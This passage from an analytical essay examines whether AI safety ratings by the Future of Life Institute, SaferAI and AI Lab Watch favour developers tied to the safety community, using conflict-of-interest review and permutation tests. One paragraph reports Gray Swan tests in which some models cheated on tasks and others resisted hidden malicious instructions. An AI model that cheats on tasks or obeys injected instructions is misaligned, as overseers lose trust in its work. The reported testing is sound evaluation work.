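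The first two routes clearly exist and probably widen the gap between strong-tie and weak-tie developers somewhat. In the clearest case of the third, SaferAI helped G42, a weak-tie developer, with its framework. If that help had any effect on G42's score, it raised it. The overlaps of people and money are publicly documented, but I know of no evidence that they have changed a grade.

### The choice of subject

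The Future of Life Institute gives a sixth of its score to existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject, and justifies including it by citing prominent researchers who consider it urgent. Companies that don't share the concern have little to show in this category. The institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risk and sometimes dismissing it. An information-sharing indicator also covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the safety community, whatever it does in practice.

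SaferAI's ratings have a milder version of the same problem. Stelling and colleagues suggest four risk domains that a framework should cover: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, which has the lowest total score, explicitly rejected radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication. It argued that the studies behind them were methodologically immature and often lacked clear threat models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on SaferAI's criterion for explaining why a framework excludes a risk, so Cohere got 10% or less despite giving a reason. Its reason may have been too thin or covered too few of the missing risks, but a rater who shared Cohere's doubts might have given it a higher score.

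SaferAI's answer to a charge of bias is that its criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This is a good answer for much of the governance dimension. For example, people can think a company should have an internal audit, on which seven of the twelve developers scored 0%, without believing in runaway AI. The answer is weaker elsewhere, because raters can't learn from aviation which AI risks to look for, and because the proposal behind the criteria also draws on emerging practice at AI companies, where strong-tie developers published the first frameworks. The resemblance between SaferAI's criteria and the EU's code of practice is not independent support, because SaferAI was involved in work on the code, according to its funding page on Manifund, a site where donors finance projects.

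Whether the raters' choice of subject counts as bias depends on what the study is about. If a researcher is studying precautions against catastrophe, the ratings should cover those, and a company that ignores the danger should do badly. If she calls her outcome "safety" without qualification, the ratings favour companies that worry about the same things as the raters. The Future of Life Institute also grades current harms, but it concedes that those grades leave out effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs.

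Mistral made a related objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models even though businesses can build their own controls into them and outsiders can scrutinise them. At least one indicator does work against such models. It covers protections against removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can do little to prevent once anyone can download the weights. The penalty mostly affects the weak-tie group, but it has some basis. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, in which open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

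### Indicators that record ties

Three of the institute's 37 indicators are contaminated, because they partly record a relationship with the rater or with the wider safety community.

One rating gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. Max Tegmark told Axios that the growing number of responses "shows that they care". A company may also answer because its staff know and trust the people asking. All three developers with strong ties answered, compared with only two of the six with weak ties.

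Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, so the indicator measures support for the rater's own campaign. It probably does little to separate the two groups, because any company trying to build superintelligence has a reason not to sign.

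Support for outside safety researchers is the most important of the three indicators. Companies earn credit for mentoring, funding and collaborating with outside researchers and for giving them access to models. A researcher would count almost exactly these links when deciding which companies have strong ties. The Future of Life Institute reports that its panel found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies outscored the rest in existential safety only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers, so one of the two reasons for their lead is a contaminated indicator.

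We can estimate how much the three indicators might matter if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally. Suppose that answering the survey earned an A+ (4.3 points) and not answering earned nothing. Suppose also that every strong-tie developer got an A+ for the other two indicators and every weak-tie developer got an F. The survey and the statement would each be worth 1/60 of the total score, and support for researchers 1/24, so together they would add

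$4.3\left(\frac{1}{60}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.30$

grade points to the gap between the groups. That is under a fifth of the gap of about 1.7 calculated below, and the assumptions are extreme. But reviewers set their own weights, so the true effect could be larger.

AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so we can remove the suspect category, which scores developers on boosting safety research. With every category included, developers with strong ties average 22.0% and those with weak ties average 3.0%, a gap of 19.0 points. Without that category, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the gap is 15.4 points. Most of the difference remains, but a researcher who kept the category would overstate the gap by almost a quarter.

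Some indicators reflect both a company's safety practices and its ties to the safety community, so removing them would be a mistake. Testing by outsiders before a release is a real safety practice, but a company that hires METR to do it also gains a link to the community. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in its latest survey about their financial and governance ties to each outside tester. The answers help show whether a tester depends on the company, but not whether it belongs to the safety community. A researcher could record who did each test, then check whether the gap looks similar when counting only tests by government institutes and commercial firms.

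### Raters who advise the companies they rate

Stelling and colleagues, who ranked G42 third, disclose in their footnotes that SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. That help could have raised G42's score in two ways. The markers may have been more generous to text their colleagues had worked on. Or SaferAI, which knows its own criteria best, may have helped G42 write a framework that meets more of them. In the second case the score is accurate, and an organisation from the safety community has improved the framework, which is the kind of influence the study is looking for, at least in the written document. If someone outside SaferAI re-marked the framework without knowing whose it was and gave it a similar score, that would count against leniency.

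In the illustrative split, SaferAI's scores average 29.0% for the three strong-tie developers and 15.8% for the nine others, a difference of 13.2 points. Excluding G42, a weak-tie developer, increases the difference to 14.3 points.

METR's position is different because it gives no grades to inflate. It calls its example frameworks illustrative rather than recommendations, and says that listing a company's policy doesn't mean endorsing it. Still, a company that starts from a METR draft will probably include many of the elements METR looks for in its comparison, so a count of those elements partly reflects who took METR's advice.

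Leaving out one company doesn't solve this, since any company could have used the drafts. The researcher would have to ask each developer which templates and advisers it used. The answers would also help her measure ties, which she needs to do anyway.

### Founders, funders and reviewers

According to its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute takes no donations from large technology companies, any AI company or governments. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer whose 2021 gift created much of its endowment and who has no role in its decisions. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, paid for the institute's first grant programme soon after its founding in 2014, but xAI's grade of F shows no sign that his money bought lasting favour.

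Jaan Tallinn has the clearest ties to both the institute and a company it rates. He co-founded the institute, has donated to it and is one of its five directors. He also led Anthropic's first funding round, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Anthropic (2021) put the round at $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz invested too, and he is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the institute $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's article on the institute. So two early investors in Anthropic have links to the organisation that ranks it first.

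This doesn't show that either man affected a grade. The directors don't grade companies, and the institute says Tallinn takes part in its decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. But directors could in principle influence which subjects the index covers or who sits on the panel. The institute could remove most of the doubt by stating whether Tallinn still holds a stake in Anthropic and whether he steps aside from decisions about the index.

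The Future of Life Institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the long-term future, on its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page. That doesn't place it outside the safety community as an influence study would define it. On the same page, the institute credits its events with helping to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. It also campaigns, and lists the index on its home page beside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

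Several of the institute's reviewers belong to the same network. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Robert Trager leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Axios noted that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but such a rule normally covers stakes in the rated companies, not shared beliefs or friendships with people who work there. A careful researcher would also check whether the reviewers' own organisations receive money from the institute, which gave $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2025.

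Shared beliefs could also lower the ratings of the strong-tie developers. Someone who thinks building very advanced AI is reckless has little reason to rate the companies closest to doing it leniently. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

We know less about SaferAI's funding. It told Manifund that it had several institutional and private funders from "the wider AI safety space" but couldn't publish a detailed list, so outsiders can't check whether any of them have invested in a rated company. Adam Gleave, who made a grant to SaferAI through Manifund, declared no significant relationship with its team. SaferAI's staff have more varied backgrounds than its funders. The head of research came from the consultancy Gartner, the head of standards had worked as an engineer in aviation, and one adviser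 used to be a senior director at Microsoft, a weak-tie developer. AI Lab Watch had no funding, but its outlook could still have biased its ratings.

### Why harsh grades don't settle the matter

The raters criticise even the companies closest to them. No company has an overall grade above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its pause commitment "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others criticised the company's lack of an independent audit and its "questionable military engagements".

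However, an influence study compares groups, and a rater can be harsh with everyone while being a little less harsh with some. Suppose that company $i$ deserves a score of $q_i$ for its practice. The rater takes $s$ points off every company out of general severity and adds $b$ points for companies with strong ties. If $T_i$ is 1 for a strong-tie developer and 0 for the others, the score is

$Y_i = q_i - s + bT_i$

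and the gap between the group averages is

$D = (\bar{q}_{strong} - \bar{q}_{weak}) + b$

The severity $s$ cancels out, but the favour $b$ remains. If a panel took one grade point off every company and then added 0.3 points for those it knew well, every grade would look tough, but $D$ would still be 0.3 points too large. This holds as long as no score hits the bottom of the scale.

Detailed criticism of Anthropic isn't good evidence of fairness either, because Anthropic publishes more than most companies and so gives reviewers more to criticise. Their comments on DeepSeek were much shorter because it had published less.

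SaferAI's mark for Google DeepMind is better evidence because it is low relative to other developers' marks. A rater with a strong general preference for strong-tie developers would probably not have put Google DeepMind's framework below those of Meta and G42. But Google DeepMind is only one company, and the other two strong-tie developers took the top two places.

### Removing whole domains

If the bias came mainly from the Future of Life Institute's most suspect subjects, removing those subjects should shrink the gap. Because grades for single indicators aren't available, a researcher can only remove whole domains. The table shows average grades in the Summer 2026 edition, calculated from the published letter grades using the illustrative split.

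| Domain | Strong-tie average | Weak-tie average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| All six | 2.20 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

Without the existential safety domain, the gap between the groups rises from 1.68 to 1.78. If we also remove information sharing, which contains the survey and the superintelligence statement, the gap is 1.74. So the two domains with the three contaminated indicators do not explain the gap.

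The increase may look odd, since existential safety is the domain we would most expect to favour the strong-tie developers. It happens because the panel graded that domain so severely. The best companies got only a D+, and the six others couldn't get lower than an F, so the largest gap possible with the three strong-tie developers' grades is 1.20.

Rounding down to the nearest letter also widens the gap slightly, from 1.56 with the published overall scores to 1.68 with letter grades. It lowers the weak-tie developers' scores more, because any score under 0.7 becomes an F.

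The current harms domain has the smallest gap apart from existential safety, and it depends least on what companies say about themselves. It includes results from four sets of benchmarks, two of which come from Stanford. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got an F in risk assessment but a C- in current harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The gap in this domain is still large, at 1.43. But the same panel graded it, and another of the benchmark sets comes from the Center for AI Safety, which belongs to the safety community.

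In all six domains, every strong-tie developer has a higher grade than every weak-tie developer, so no choice of domains could reverse the result. The test can't detect a halo effect that runs through every domain, because removing one domain removes only that domain's share of the bias.

### Raters from outside the community

To detect a general preference, a researcher needs a second rater who doesn't share it. Political scientists have faced this problem with Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom worldwide. Critics suspect it of favouring US allies. One test is to subtract another democracy index's score for each country from Freedom House's score and see whether the difference is larger for allies. If the other index measures the same thing without the same bias, the subtraction removes the real differences between countries and leaves the bias.

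The AI equivalent would be a rater who knows catastrophic risk well but has no links to the safety community. Such raters are hard to find because people who study this risk closely enough to grade companies on it tend to join the community. The available alternatives either have links of their own or measure something else.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani scored AI producers from 0 to 1 on pluralism, or how far the people affected by AI can shape its development. The score covers participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20. Google DeepMind and Mistral both scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud scored near 0.14. Mistral scored about the same as Google DeepMind, though it is last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

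*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) offers a different kind of check. Its criteria came from the British government, but its fifteen scorers included alignment researchers, and Stein-Perlman was a co-author. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

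The ratings use different scales, so the next table shows each gap between strong-tie and weak-tie developers divided by the standard deviation of the six scores. With three companies on each side, the largest possible result is 2. Where Mushkani gives a range, the calculation uses its midpoint.

| Rating | Weak-tie developers compared | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 1.8 |
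| Mushkani | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 1.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 1.5 |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 1.4 |

The strong-tie developers lead in all four ratings, but their lead is smaller in Mushkani's than in the institute's. In a Freedom House test, that difference would be a sign of bias. We would also expect it without bias if the three companies were better at preventing catastrophe than at consulting the public, so we can't use it to measure how much bias there is.

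Mushkani's scores are also very uncertain. He averages only the indicators for which he found evidence, and the median producer had evidence on about 18% of them. He also calculates a lower bound, which counts every unknown as zero, and an upper bound, which gives every unknown full marks. If coverage were the same in all four parts, the bounds would be 0.03 and 0.85 for a producer with median coverage and a score of 0.14, and 0.13 and 0.73 for OpenAI, which has about 40% coverage. The same method would work well for the Future of Life Institute's "Not Mentioned" entries if somebody graded its indicators one by one.

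The lower half of the table suggests that SaferAI's choice of criteria didn't create the gap in its ratings, since a government's checklist produced a gap of about the same size. It is little evidence on whether the scorers were biased, because they had ties to the AI safety community both times. The checklist itself wasn't neutral between companies, since it had a section on responsible capability scaling, where Anthropic did particularly well as the only company that had published a policy.

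Microsoft's standing depended heavily on which topics were rated. It tied with Google DeepMind on the government's list, partly because of security controls that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called excellent, but AI Lab Watch's 2025 scores put it far behind. Some of the difference may reflect what the companies did in the two years between the ratings, but a list that gives more space to conventional security suits an established software company better.

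Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT also worked on, measures how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. In the 2025 edition, IBM came top with 95 points out of 100 and xAI got 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle of the ranking, along with Amazon and Meta, so the strong-tie developers don't stand out as they do in the safety ratings. IBM doesn't appear in either SaferAI's ratings or the Future of Life Institute's index, so the raters' choice of companies also affects who looks like a leader. The comparison with the safety ratings is limited, though, because a company could be very open about its training data and never test for dangerous capabilities.

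Intergovernmental work is less useful for this purpose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a comparative report in September 2025, which the Future of Life Institute lists among related efforts. The report summarises what companies chose to disclose under a voluntary G7 scheme, so it can't show how companies that didn't take part compare.

Tests of how models behave depend less on a grader's opinion. iAfrica reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's tests of cheating on tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, but two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process. The strong-tie developers do well overall but not in every case, and the results depend on which models and hazards the testers choose.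 Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also has links to rated companies. It developed twelve new benchmarks with NVIDIA, and co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

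## How much does the choice of rating change an estimate of influence?

With the illustrative split, the strong-tie developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) lead the rest in all three scored ratings, so the choice of rating changes the size of the estimate but not its direction. Choices within a single rating also change the size. In SaferAI's scores alone, the gap between the two groups ranges from 9 to 21 points out of 100, depending on which companies and which part of the score a researcher uses.

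### Why more companies don't remove bias

The earlier formula gave each company the score $q_i$ that its practice deserves, plus a bonus $b$ for strong-tie developers ($T_i = 1$). Raters also make random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. With an error $e_i$ added, and the rater's general severity left out because it cancels, the measured score is

$Y_i = q_i + bT_i + e_i$

and the gap between the group averages is

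$D = (\bar{q}_{strong} - \bar{q}_{weak}) + b + (\bar{e}_{strong} - \bar{e}_{weak})$

The random errors partly cancel within each group, more so in larger groups. The bonus doesn't cancel, because every strong-tie developer gets it in full.

For example, take a true difference of 8 points, a bonus of 5 and random errors with a standard deviation of 3. With three strong-tie and nine weak-tie developers, the noise in $D$ has a standard deviation of

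$3\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{9}} = 2$

so the researcher would typically find a gap of 13 points, give or take 2. With four times as many companies in each group, she would find 13 points, give or take 1. She would be more confident in a number that is still 5 points too high.

### The gap in SaferAI's scores

In the totals from Stelling and colleagues, the two groups average 29.0 and 15.8, a gap of 13.2 points. Leaving out G42 or moving it to the strong-tie group makes little difference, with gaps of 14.3 and 13.0 points respectively.

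Google DeepMind affects the gap between the strong-tie and weak-tie averages more than Anthropic does. Its score of 20% is only about 4 points above the weak-tie average, so excluding it would widen the gap to 17.7 points. Excluding Anthropic would narrow the gap to 10.7 points. Because each company makes up a third of the strong-tie average, a researcher with good reasons to classify one of them differently could change her estimate by several points.

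### Companies without a framework

SaferAI has no score for the eight developers listed earlier without a published framework. If the researcher gives each a zero, the weak-tie average drops to 8.4 and the gap grows to 20.6 points.

Leaving out companies that haven't published a framework can bias the estimate. Publishing a framework is one of the things the safety community wanted companies to do, so a study that includes only publishers selects its companies partly by the outcome it is meant to explain. The weak-tie developers that published are probably more careful on average than those that didn't. If so, leaving out the others makes the weak-tie group look better than it is and the gap between the groups look smaller.

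Zeros aren't neutral either, because they are accurate only for adoption and combine two outcomes in one number. Of the 20.6-point gap, 13.2 points are the original gap and 7.4 come entirely from whether a company published anything.

It is also unclear how many zeros to add. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately from the companies with no framework, since each published something related. Scoring those two as zero would increase the gap to 21.5. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek only as examples of developers that neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so a researcher could add others. Every extra zero brings the gap closer to its maximum of 29.0, the strong-tie average.

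Five of the eight companies are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in its July 2025 edition that self-governance and information sharing are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies there rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI. If the researcher adds zeros only for the three companies from elsewhere (Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute), the gap is 17.2 points. Part of the difference between 17.2 and 20.6 may therefore reflect nationality rather than ties.

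The best solution is probably to report whether a developer published a framework separately from how that framework was rated. All three strong-tie developers published a framework, compared with nine of the seventeen weak-tie developers. Among those that published, the average rating was 29.0 for strong-tie developers and 15.8 for weak-tie developers.

### Could chance explain the gap?

There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve companies, few enough for a researcher to check them all. If the strong-tie label were unrelated to the scores, each trio would be equally likely to carry it. So we can count how many trios have scores that add up to at least 87, the total for the three companies that actually have the label.

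Only three of the 220 possible groups of three companies have a gap this large. Each contains Anthropic and OpenAI, and the third member is G42 (a total of 91), Meta (88) or Google DeepMind (87). The probability of a gap this large is therefore $3/220 \approx 0.014$. This exact permutation test requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The table repeats the test for other choices a researcher might make with the same ratings.

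| Choice | Gap | Groupings with at least this gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, twelve companies | 13.2 | 3 of 220 | 0.014 |
| G42 left out | 14.3 | 2 of 165 | 0.012 |
| G42 in the strong-tie group | 13.0 | 2 of 495 | 0.004 |
| Eight companies added as zeros | 20.6 | 3 of 1,140 | 0.003 |
| Risk treatment only | 19.6 | 2 of 220 | 0.009 |
| Risk identification only | 13.3 | 3 of 220 | 0.014 |
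| Governance only | 12.6 | 21 of 220 | 0.095 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation only | 8.7 | 8 of 220 | 0.036 |

The gap on governance is almost the same as the gap on the total score, but its probability is much higher. Google DeepMind scored 11% on governance and G42 scored 38%, so many other trios would do as well. A researcher who cared most about governance and used the conventional 5% cut-off would find no clear difference to explain.

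Adding the eight zeros has the opposite effect. It makes the result look less than a fifth as likely to be due to chance, even though the researcher has learned nothing about how those companies test their models.

A low probability doesn't show that ties raised the scores, because nobody assigned ties to companies at random. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also the three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit. A test of whether early practice at writing frameworks explained the scores would use the same three companies and get the same 0.014. The test also can't distinguish an effect of ties from a bonus given by the raters, since either would raise the same three companies' scores.

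### The other two ratings

The Future of Life Institute's published scores from July 2026 average 2.32 for the strong-tie developers and 0.75 for the weak-tie ones, a gap of 1.56 grade points. Excluding the Chinese companies narrows the gap only slightly, to 1.55. On AI Lab Watch (2025), the gap was 19.0 points.

The three strong-tie developers take the top three places in both ratings. The probability that a randomly chosen trio would do so is 1 in 84 (0.012) for the index and 1 in 35 (0.029) for AI Lab Watch. Because AI Lab Watch covers only seven companies, 0.029 is the lowest probability this test could give, however far ahead the leaders were.

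These gaps are on different scales and cover different companies. To compare them, we can use only the five companies that all three raters scored (the strong-tie developers plus Meta and xAI) and divide each gap by the standard deviation of that rater's five scores. The result is 1.4 for SaferAI and 1.9 for both the index and AI Lab Watch, out of a possible maximum of about 2.0. A researcher who used SaferAI's ratings would therefore report a gap about a quarter smaller than with either of the other two, even with the same companies in each group.

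### How large would the bonus have to be?

Bias would explain the whole gap only if $b$ equaled $D$. We can check whether that is plausible by subtracting the gap from each strong-tie developer's score.

With SaferAI's scores, that would leave Anthropic with 20.8%, OpenAI with 19.8% and Google DeepMind with 6.8%. Google DeepMind's framework would score lowest of the twelve, below Cohere's at 8%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind would get 0.45, slightly less than DeepSeek, and Anthropic would rank below Meta. On AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's score would be negative, which isn't possible.

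A uniform bonus is therefore a poor explanation for the entire gap. If raters instead favoured only Anthropic and OpenAI, SaferAI would have had to add about 20 points to each company's score to produce the gap, more than half of what each scored.

The bias we can estimate is much smaller than the gap. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the three contaminated indicators in the index account for at most 0.30 points, or about a fifth of the gap. Removing AI Lab Watch's category for boosting safety research also shrinks its gap by about a fifth. At SaferAI, the known conflict of interest concerns G42 and would narrow the gap if it had any effect. These estimates don't rule out a general preference for strong-tie developers, which nobody has measured.

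But even a bias much too small to explain the whole gap could undermine a study's conclusion. The next table shows how large a bonus would raise the permutation test's probability above 5%, the usual cut-off.

| Rating | Gap | Bonus that pushes the probability above 5% | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 13.2 points | 6 points | 45% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1.56 grade points | 1.05 grade points | 67% |
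| AI Lab Watch | 19.0 points | 12.8 points | 67% |

SaferAI's result is the most fragile. A 6-point bonus would mean that its researchers scored all three strong-tie developers, and no others, one 25-point step too high on criteria that carry about a quarter of the weight. That would be a lot of favoritism from a team that ranked Google DeepMind below Meta, but it is possible. For the index, the panel's average would have to be about a full letter grade too high in every domain. If half of the reviewers graded fairly, the others would have to grade two letters too high.

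Some of the gap is therefore probably real. But it may come from wealth, capabilities or an early start, so the gap isn't an estimate of influence even if $b$ is zero.

### Comparing editions

A researcher might hope to avoid the bias by studying changes. If the rater gives the same bonus in both editions, it disappears when she subtracts one gap from the other:

$D_2 - D_1 = (\Delta\bar{q}_{strong} - \Delta\bar{q}_{weak}) + (b_2 - b_1)$

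Here $\Delta$ is the change between editions, and random errors are left out. The method works only if the bonus stays constant, which is unlikely if the criteria, evidence or reviewers change.

Counting every company in each edition, the gap grew from 1.28 to 1.56 between the last two editions of the index. Mistral joined in the second of these and came last. Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap grew only to 1.48, so Mistral's arrival accounts for nearly a third of the apparent change.

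The remaining growth of 0.20 points arose because the weak-tie average fell by 0.24 while the strong-tie average fell by only 0.04. This difference could mean that close ties protect companies against backsliding, but it could also partly reflect a missing survey response. xAI, which had one of the largest falls, did not return the institute's survey after answering it in earlier editions. Without xAI, the gap grew by 0.13 points.

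The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could also have changed the scores. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators for current harms equally, a company that scored two grade points lower on the new ones than on the old ones would lose 0.07 points overall, which is more than the decline in the strong-tie average. A company could lose those points for a military contract it had signed long before the previous edition.

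The panel also changes over longer periods. According to the Future of Life Institute, only four of the seven people who graded the first edition in 2024 (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) were still on the panel in Summer 2026.

SaferAI's editions have a similar problem, even among those based only on frameworks. Longterm Wiki reproduces a news report with earlier scores for five companies: Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The gap is 9.3 points with these scores and 10.5 with the later scores for the same companies. Part of the increase came from Meta losing a point, apparently without changing its framework.

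Stanford's transparency index shows how large such effects might be. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. That edition also introduced new indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the 18-point fall also reflects harder questions and a different set of companies.

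Even accurate scores could mislead a researcher who chose the wrong dates. Before the Seoul summit, only the strong-tie developers had frameworks. If those frameworks already deserved the 29.0% that SaferAI later gave them, and the nine weak-tie developers count as zero, the gap was 29.0 points before the summit and 13.2 points afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that close ties had lowered scores by 15.8 points, when the weak-tie developers had actually started from zero and partly caught up. They may have used ideas from the same safety community to do so.

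Raters can also change the frameworks they rate. Stelling and colleagues note that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. If a company rewrote its framework to match SaferAI's published checklist, its score would rise and the safety community would have influenced the text, but the company's testing might not change.

A sound before-and-after comparison would need:

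1. The same companies in both periods.
2. The same markers and criteria for old and new evidence, with the documents in random order and company names and dates hidden where possible.
3. A dated change in ties that affected some companies and not others, such as a new partnership with a safety organisation. Companies whose ties were always close can't show what happens when ties become closer.
4. At least two rounds of scores before that change, to check whether the groups were already moving apart.
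5. A record of laws, summits and new models that could have affected the groups differently.

No rater's published editions provide all of this. A researcher could come closest by collecting dated versions of the frameworks and having one team rate them again.

### A related study of voluntary commitments

No published study seems to use SaferAI's ratings, the Future of Life Institute's index or AI Lab Watch as the outcome in an estimate of the safety community's influence. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses its own rubric to assess how well companies had kept promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024.

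They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies, using only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 entries before discussion. The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. If both scorers said "yes" about that often, they would have agreed on about half the entries by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.5. This is moderate agreement, which suggests that even simple yes-or-no ratings can be noisy.

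The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. This is the same kind of comparison as $D$, but it groups companies by Forum membership instead of ties to the safety community.

One of its indicators is also contaminated, because it gives companies credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies got that credit, largely because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. If all six members were among the seven, removing the indicator would reduce the gap from 33.7 points to about 32, so it explains little of the difference.

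How researchers score missing evidence also affects the estimate. Wang and colleagues treated the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images as met by companies that made neither, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2%. A researcher who gives zeros to companies without a framework instead counts the absence against them.

Wang and colleagues don't claim that membership caused the higher scores. Companies that signed the commitments in the first round also scored higher, averaging 69.0% compared with 44.6% for the second round. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same explanation could account for a link between scores and ties with the safety community.

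Among the twelve companies SaferAI rated, those that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 average 24.0%, and the others average 14.2%. This 9.8-point gap is about three quarters of the gap between strong-tie and weak-tie developers. All three strong-tie developers are members, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so with only twelve companies we can't separate the effect of close ties from whatever else the large developers have in common.

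## What would measure a developer's testing more directly?

The system card or model card that a developer publishes with a new model is the most direct public evidence of what it tested. Coding these reports item by item is the most practical way to measure how much testing developers do. Measuring how well they test is harder because it requires outsiders who can repeat the tests or inspect the developers' records.

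### Coding model reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a checklist for part of this work, with 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover why the test matters, how evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's full ability, what the results were, how human experts did on the same test, and how the developer reached its conclusions. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body that vouches for it publicly.

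STREAM applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming. It also measures the quality of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a developer could do well by fully describing a weak test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One or more reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, and none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark but 8 of 22 for another, and Google DeepMind's best result was 5 of 19.

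Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI ran o3 on a version of a virology test in which each question has one right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. A coder who recorded only that OpenAI ran a virology test would have missed this problem with the format. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily careless.

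An influence study can't use Reed and colleagues' results as its outcome, because all three companies they covered are strong-tie developers in the illustrative split. They chose detailed reports and noted that some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare. Their procedure is still worth copying. For most tests, two analysts coded the report independently, all three authors then settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before the results were final. A researcher comparing strong-tie and weak-tie developers should also keep the codes from before the companies commented, since only companies that reply can correct errors that hurt them.

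### A short coding sheet

A study of influence needs a sheet that is shorter than STREAM and covers more kinds of risk. The one below uses the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading sheets. A real study should code the system cards themselves and add newer models.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (strong-tie) | xAI, Grok 4.1 (weak-tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, deception and sabotage | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, deception, manipulation |
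| Version tested | The released version, plus earlier ones | No information |
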